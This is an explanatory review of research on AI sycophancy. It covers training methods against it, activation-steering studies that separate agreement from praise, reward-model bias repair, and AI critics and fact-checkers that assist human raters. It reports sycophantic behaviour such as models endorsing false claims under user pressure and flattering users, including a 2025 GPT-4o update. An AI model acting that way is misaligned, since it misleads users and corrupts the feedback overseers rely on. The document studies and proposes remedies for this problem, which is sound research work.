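The training examples were false theorems like the ones in the test, so an unfamiliar template can't explain the weak result. Difficulty is a better explanation. On problems that required a proof, the untrained model accepted 44 per cent of the false versions when it could solve the original problem, and 67 per cent when it could not. Petrov and colleagues had also kept only the replies in which the model succeeded, so their examples mostly gave it practice at refuting theorems it could already refute. Some of the remaining failures probably aren't sycophancy, because a model that can't solve a problem may not notice that the statement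 is false.

A rerun of the original method in August 2026 gave a very different result. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions about general knowledge, science and common myths, each with a statement from a user giving their opinion on the answer. They trained SmolLM3 on 800 of the questions, both with and without the user's statement. On 100 test questions of the same kind, adding the user's statement changed 24 per cent of the model's answers before training and 1 per cent after.

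The two studies used different models and measures of sycophancy, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But their results fit the reason Wei and colleagues gave for their fourth step. A model can learn to set the user's opinion aside if it has a better basis for its answer, and training on opinions doesn't provide one.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Mytsyk and colleagues compared the synthetic-data method with their own, which needs no correct answers. Their method adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Prelec reasoned that people who hold a view take it as evidence that others hold it too, so they should expect it to be more common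 than the rest of the group predicts.

Here the respondents are 64 replies from the same model to the same question. Each reply contains an answer and a predicted percentage. The reward for an answer is

ln(share of replies that gave it / share that the replies predicted)

plus a second term that rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a user insists that people use only ten per cent of their brains. Sixty per cent of the model's replies call the claim true and 40 per cent call it false, but every reply also predicts that 75 per cent will call it true. "False" therefore scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "true" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Training on these scores moves the model towards "false" without anyone looking up the answer.

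This works only if the predictions are reasonably good. If the replies had predicted an even split, "true" would have earned 0.18 and "false" −0.22, and training would have made the model more sycophantic. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, with suitable predictions and a large enough group, honest answers earn more on average than sycophantic ones, but they do not prove that training therefore reduces sycophancy. When they removed the reward for accurate predictions, the model gave the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so it can get a perfect sycophancy score while being right only half the time.

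The full reward reduced the share of changed answers from 23 to 4 per cent and raised accuracy when the user stated an opinion from 80 to 93 per cent. This was close to the synthetic-data result, since a difference of three answers in 100 questions means little, but the full reward took about 80 times as much computing. Three of the four other small models tested showed no clear improvement on these questions, though at least one of those had been much less sycophantic to begin with. Rewarding accurate predictions alone worked nearly as well as the full reward, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer given, and the theory does not explain why.

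Another drawback of training without an answer key is that it rewards whatever answer the model gives when nobody is pressing it. If that answer is the myth about brains, the model will go on repeating it, and more computing won't fix this.

### Training a model to match its own answers

*Consistency training* is a cheaper way to avoid needing an answer key. The developer asks the model a question with no opinion attached and records its reply, then adds a user's opinion to the question and trains the model to give the same reply. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested this on five Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In their sycophancy examples, a user says which option they like in a multiple-choice question and asks what the model thinks.

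They also tried a version that penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts, measured over the text that both prompts end with. In the table, "resists" is how often a model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and "accuracy" is its score on the same test with no suggestion.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B resists | Gemma 3 27B accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash accuracy |
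|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| On an older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| On the model's own answers | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| On the model's own internal activity | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |

The second row shows one advantage of using the model's own replies. The older answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training Gemini on them lowered its accuracy by 24 points. A fixed set of answers also goes out of date when a developer changes its guidelines, but the developer can generate new replies at any time. The gain in resistance was large for Gemma but only about 3 points for Gemini, which had less to correct.

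The method assumes that the model behaves well when no opinion is present. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it could otherwise make a model consistently bad. It also assumes that the added text is irrelevant, which a person has to judge. Their experiments still relied partly on answer keys, because the invented users always favoured an option the researchers knew to be wrong. A model could therefore do well in training partly by avoiding whatever the user favours. The resistance test would not reveal this, because its users were always wrong too.

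### Why less agreement need not mean less flattery

A model that has stopped endorsing false claims may still call users brilliant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that agreement and praise are separable inside several open models. They collected replies with and without a behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim, and averaged the model's internal activity over each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and adding or subtracting activity along it should make the behaviour more or less common.

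They did this for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. In Qwen3-30B, pushing along the direction for false agreement changed how often it occurred by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the model's layers. The larger of the two changes in the other behaviours averaged only about 1 point. The behaviours separated less cleanly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where pushing along the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

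This may explain why a repair carries over to few other behaviours. The examples of Wei and colleagues require only a verdict of "agree" or "disagree" and contain no compliments, so training on them does little directly to change whatever produces praise. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users and endorsed their doubts, and training on such examples might have reduced the endorsement but not the flattery. This is an inference, because Vennemeyer and colleagues adjusted the activity of finished models and did not retrain them, and ordinary training could change both behaviours at once.

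More encouragingly, they also found that true and false agreement look almost identical in a model's early layers but separate later on, so it should be possible to reduce false agreement and keep true agreement. However, the main experiments included only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. On harder questions without this filter, the researchers could still change each kind of agreement separately, but less cleanly. A model that doesn't know whether the user is right has little basis for telling the two kinds apart, which is the same limit the false theorems showed.

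### Who decides what counts as a bias

All these methods start from a fault that somebody has already noticed. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to find faults automatically, and they repair the reward model itself. They train a language model to suggest why the reward model scored one of two replies higher, for instance because it restates the user's situation. They test each explanation by adding the feature to the lower-scoring reply and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Explanations from their best version passed 48 per cent of the time, compared with at most 38 per cent for those from GPT-4o.

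To repair a reward model, researchers pick out the features that look like bad reasons for a high score. GPT-4o then writes counterexamples by adding one of these features to a reply that people had rejected, without making the reply any better. The reward model trains on pairs in which the reply that people preferred is still ranked above the counterexample.

Training on the counterexamples raised the three reward models' overall scores on a test of such weaknesses by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. Their scores on the test's sycophancy questions changed by +3.8, +1.0 and −2.4 points. The same amount of ordinary preference data lowered all three sycophancy scores, so the counterexamples did better than the obvious alternative, but they did not solve the problem.

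He and colleagues first select candidate biases by keeping only features that help explain cases where the reward model's judgement differed from the human rating. GPT-5.5 then groups and filters these candidates, and GPT-4o checks that each counterexample is still the worse reply.

This procedure can catch mistakes that the reward model has added to the ratings, but it is poorly suited to catching mistakes that the model learned from them. In the brain example, if the dataset records the majority's choice and the reward model also scores the agreeing reply higher, the two match, and the pair counts as evidence that nothing is wrong.

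The filtering also involves debatable judgements. One of the six biases on the final list for one reward model is adding precise ranges or caveats that make an answer look more credible. In the example given, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the "biased" reply adds that it is roughly 80 to 90 per cent confident in its estimate. If that figure is made up, the reward model should not score the reply higher for it. But a reward model that learned to penalise stated uncertainty in general would push chatbots towards overconfidence, and another bias on the same list is wording that is more assertive than the evidence warrants. A third is repeating the user's circumstances or feelings so as to seem empathetic, which some of the users who found GPT-5 cold might have considered polite.

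### Questions with no answer key

Hardly anyone will object to the answers developers mark as correct for claims about films and arithmetic. Developers could write examples about values in the same format, but they would have to decide which answers were right, and the model would learn their values instead of the raters'. The filter in the fourth step would not prevent this, because it would keep the questions on which the model already agreed with the developers.

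A user's opinion is sometimes relevant to such questions. Someone who hates crowds and asks whether to have a big wedding has supplied the most important fact. A model that gave everyone the same advice about weddings would be less sycophantic by some measures, but much less useful. Wei and colleagues found that after this training, models echoed their users up to 10 per cent less on political and philosophical questions. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because there was no standard for judging whether the new answers were better.

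Consistency training requires less knowledge from the developer. A developer can believe that the verdict on a novel should not depend on who wrote it without knowing what the verdict should be. They could show a model the same chapters twice, once as a stranger's work and once as the user's own first novel, and train it to give the second version the assessment it gave the first. Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief like the developer's a normative assumption. Most people would probably accept this one for judgements of quality, but they might not accept it for tone or detail, since a nervous beginner and a publisher need different things from a reader.

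Even then, people's ratings have already shaped the model that assesses the stranger's novel. If raters reward generous comments on anybody's writing, the model will overpraise both manuscripts, and there will be no difference for consistency training to correct.

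## AI-written critiques and fact-checks for raters

Synthetic examples take raters out of the process. Developers can also keep raters as the judges and help them spot flaws by having an AI model criticise a reply or look up the facts behind it. In the brain example, raters would see the same two replies next to a quotation from a neuroscience textbook.

This relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A programmer might read a page of code for half an hour without noticing a bug, yet confirm it within a minute once someone points to the line. If most flaws are like this, people can judge work they could not review alone, perhaps including work by AI systems more capable than they are.

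### Flaws that raters would have missed

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI-written critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. They trained a language model to imitate human-written critiques. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

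Raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight AI-written critiques. Raters with critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in about the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78 per cent of model-written summaries, while raters working alone did so in 54 per cent. They also gave these summaries a lower average score, 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

Raters may accept bad critiques, so a longer list of flaws is not necessarily a better one. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with critiques and 27 per cent of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The people who planted the flaws also judged the raters' other criticisms. They considered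 71 per cent valid with AI help and 73 per cent without it, so by their judgement the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

An appendix reports a less encouraging result from an earlier experiment, in which Saunders and colleagues tried critiques on comparisons, the kind of rating that RLHF usually needs. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the right answer. Human-written critiques significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but the gain from AI-written ones was small enough to be noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. The test was also harsh, because a rater who noticed a real flaw that the five people had missed would count as wrong.

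A critic may also detect a bad summary without being able to explain what is wrong with it, which gives raters no help in finding the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found that their model was better at picking out its own weak summaries than at writing critiques that exposed their flaws, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it with RLHF instead of imitation. This brings back the original problem, because raters who can't judge a program may not be able to judge a critique of it either. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by planting bugs:

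1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and adds a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug, as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it doesn't, they try a harder bug.
4. They rank several AI-written critiques of the altered code, together with their own description.
5. The critic trains on these rankings through RLHF.

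In one case, a contractor planted a bug by changing code that made several separate lists so that it made several references to a single list, and editing one would change them all. Because the contractor knows where the bug is, they can easily tell whether a critique has found it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even at finding bugs that nobody had planted, though GPT-4 judged that comparison.

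McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with paid reviewers from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques to the reviewers' more than 80 per cent of the time. For natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred AI-written critiques 63 per cent of the time. The 63 per cent figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because planted bugs resemble the ones CriticGPT was trained on. However, the test included only natural bugs that a rater had already caught, so they were probably easier than average for people to find.

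CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the reviewers did. The more points a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both a real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

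A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The setting that would produce the best ratings is unknown, because testing each one would mean collecting ratings and training a model again.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were much more thorough than those of reviewers working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, so the reviewers contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

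McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and reconsidered the answer. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters saw "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may come from CriticGPT selecting the weaker answers for review, which would be useful in itself. But nobody independently checked how many of the reported problems were real.

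Nor did anyone train a new model on the assisted ratings to see if it wrote better code. McAleese and colleagues assume that it would, but they warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases while removing old ones. The earlier example of five independent raters shows how this might happen. Each was right 70 per cent of the time, and their majority was right 84 per cent of the time. Suppose they all start following a critic that is right 80 per cent of the time. All five now make the same mistakes, so their majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, down from 84. A developer who measured only individual accuracy would miss this decline, because each rater has improved by 10 points.

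### Dividing the work between raters and an AI fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task where they could measure such effects. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were in, Bridgers explained that they chose fact-checking partly because the truth of a factual claim is arguably more objective than a preference or a judgement of quality.

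The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference answer. The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

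Raters recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote, though an appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the vote. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, so a developer might think of dropping the raters altogether. But there were 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the raters' majority 71.3 per cent. Giving these sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI changes overall accuracy by

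share given to raters × (raters' accuracy − AI's accuracy)

which is 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. That raises the total from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. In a later round, raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. Their majority was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. The approach also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, because no rater sees the sentences it is confident about.

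### Why quotations worked better than verdicts

Before the 91.3 per cent result, Jain and colleagues had compared ten conditions, one without help and nine with different kinds of help, with about 72 people in each. Eight kinds showed raters different combinations of the fact-checker's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The ninth was a debate, in which raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

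The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. The figure of about 45 per cent follows from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
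| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The fourth row shows over-reliance, which means that raters with help do worse than they would alone when the AI is wrong. Seeing the reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these sentences, so the overall change was

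0.605 × 15 − 0.395 × 16 ≈ +2.8 points

The table's figures give 2.5, and the difference is due to rounding. A developer who looked only at this average would see a small improvement and miss that raters had become much worse at the job they were consulted for, catching the AI's errors.

Showing raters the AI's verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also caused over-reliance. The evidence was weaker for the verdict alone, where the fall in accuracy was not quite significant. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them in several places that its output could mislead them. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their ratings right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

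Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. Raters had to draw their own conclusion, and a quotation could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong one. The debate seems to have been too long. It had twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and raters may have ignored it.

The evidence for quotations is only suggestive. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine forms of help to test, one p-value that low could easily arise by chance. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is much better established (p < 0.001).

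### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues later repeated the main conditions with raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7 per cent of all sentences, up from 75.1 per cent. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Combining the AI with unassisted raters gave 90.3 per cent accuracy, and combining it with raters who saw quotations gave 90.5 per cent.

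The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, was now harmful on average, lowering individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Because the raters were practised, the AI helped them less when it was right, but it could still mislead them when it was wrong.

These results also cast doubt on how much quotations contributed to the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, while the assisted ratings came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. Practised raters without help later reached 90.3 per cent, so practice could account for about half of the rise.

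### Newer tests of assisted raters

Two 2026 projects, both led by Jain, tried other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) paired raters with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long documents and detection of deception. Letting unassisted raters answer when the model's confidence was low raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

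Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. This raised the raters' accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7. Most of the gain came from raters adopting correct suggestions. Their 5.3-point improvement on questions the model got wrong was not statistically significant.

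Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and asking raters to answer the parts the model was unsure about. This helped with reading long documents and checking facts, but it didn't help with detecting deception. There, the parts tended to be about what was said in a conversation, which drew raters' attention away from judging whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

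The larger project, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans and deceptive AI behaviour. In one form of help, raters saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

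| | Without help | With Sonnet's answers | With Gemini's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Raters' accuracy when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Raters' accuracy when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Each figure is for the most common answer among three raters. Overall accuracy barely changed, but of the roughly 35 items in 100 that Sonnet got wrong, raters without help got about 13 right and raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions got about 7. The ratings had become more like Sonnet's own answers, much as in the example of five raters following one critic.

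The comparison has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate study and cannot show that they assigned raters at random. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. That may explain part of the worst result, in which Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions by 26 points. Both kinds of help also showed raters the AI's answers, which the DeepMind experiments had already found risky. Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without a verdict as a next step, but they did not test it.

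### Critics weaker than the model they criticise

If a critic has to be as capable as the model it reviews, developers must trust one powerful system to check another. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a smaller model could serve as the critic in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A larger model answered a question, a smaller one criticised the answer, and the larger one revised it.

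On a test of following detailed instructions, the larger model's success rate rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent, but on graduate-level science questions it rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent. The third test used 60 competition mathematics problems. A model that solved 40 per cent of them critiqued one that solved 71.7 per cent, and the stronger model's score rose to 75 per cent, which is two more problems solved.

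Much of the improvement at following instructions may have come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues did not report how well the larger model did when it revised without a critique. They did test critiques chosen for being harmful, where possible ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even with these, the success rate was 68.3 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for a single attempt.

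They then trained the larger model to answer as it would after reading a good critique. Its best scores during training were 68.7 per cent on instructions and 42.7 per cent on a separate set of science questions, up from 38.2 per cent. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so the method needs reference answers, as CriticGPT's planted bugs did.

No human raters took part. The result is encouraging for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves, because it suggests that a critic can be useful without being able to solve the problem. But the model reading the critique was more capable than the critic and could ignore bad advice. A rater who reads an AI's critique is often less capable than the AI, and so less able to tell when the advice is wrong.

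### What a developer still has to know about raters

The main advantage of AI-written critiques and fact-checks is that they require few assumptions about why raters make mistakes. A developer who models what raters believe has to estimate those beliefs, but a textbook quotation can help whether a rater was misinformed or in a hurry. Raters can also check the quotation themselves, whereas a developer who applies a statistical correction reinterprets their choices without consulting them.

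Choosing a good form of help took more knowledge than this suggests. Jain and colleagues tested nine designs against reference answers and found that quotations worked better than verdicts. Without those answers, they could have measured how often raters agreed with the AI or with one another, but designs that displayed a verdict would probably have done well on both measures. Developers who follow the advice are also relying on a claim about how raters err, namely that people defer to a verdict when it comes with reasons. This claim is much simpler than a full rater model.

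Developers can reasonably test whether a form of help works before they know why, as doctors often do with drugs. But a trial is informative only about people like those who took part, and in this case even the same pool of raters responded differently after some practice. A developer would have to keep testing, and would need reference answers each time. Jain and colleagues expect these to become harder to collect as AI systems overtake the experts who supply them.

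The critic can also share the raters' blind spots. CriticGPT learned from people's rankings of critiques, and its reward model was trained partly on ordinary ChatGPT ratings. Planted bugs protect against this when somebody knows the flaw, but less so when the people planting them make the same mistake. If most of those people believed the myth about brains, they would not plant it as an error, and they might rate a critique lower for objecting to it.

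### Whether help can improve judgements of value

Jain and colleagues expect human raters to remain necessary, partly because they consider people more accurate than AI systems, by definition, on questions about human preferences. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a tired or misinformed rater can be wrong about what they themselves would want. It would be more careful to say that people are the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to get from them.

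On this view, AI help could improve judgements of value as well as fact. Suppose a group of people answer questions about how a chatbot should behave. An AI system turns their answers into draft rules and works out what the rules would mean in particular cases. Someone who dislikes a result may have noticed a value that the draft left out. The AI could also point out where an objection conflicts with something the person said earlier, and ask which they meant.

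The opposing view is that helping raters in this way treats people's values as fixed answers that they report more or less accurately. People's conclusions about values depend on what they have read and how somebody framed the argument. Their quick reactions may also be part of what they care about, in which case reflection would not simply correct them. If there is no single standard of accuracy, help cannot make raters more accurate. The alternative is to look for an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently good AI might then predict what a panel of people would decide without convening it. But somebody would have to check the predictions, most obviously by asking people.

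One dataset that Shi and colleagues used comes close to testing this. It has 800 items about which of two replies a person in a conversation preferred, with that person's own choice as the reference answer. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was also on its list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 16 per cent of the time, less often than if they had guessed. Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have made the same mistake independently. They also saw less of the conversation than the person whose preference they were judging. Still, the result gives no reason to think that raters are better at resisting an AI's suggestions about preferences than about facts.

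To help raters judge a first novel, a developer could try the design that worked best for facts and show them passages from the book without a verdict. In the DeepMind experiments, unsorted search results made no difference, and the gain came from quotations the AI selected. If an AI selects quotations about a fact poorly, raters will reach wrong answers, which a developer with reference answers can detect. With the novel, one assistant could quote the clumsiest paragraphs and another the best dialogue. Both would be quoting accurately, but raters would probably score the book differently, and the developer would have no reference answer for judging which selection was fair.
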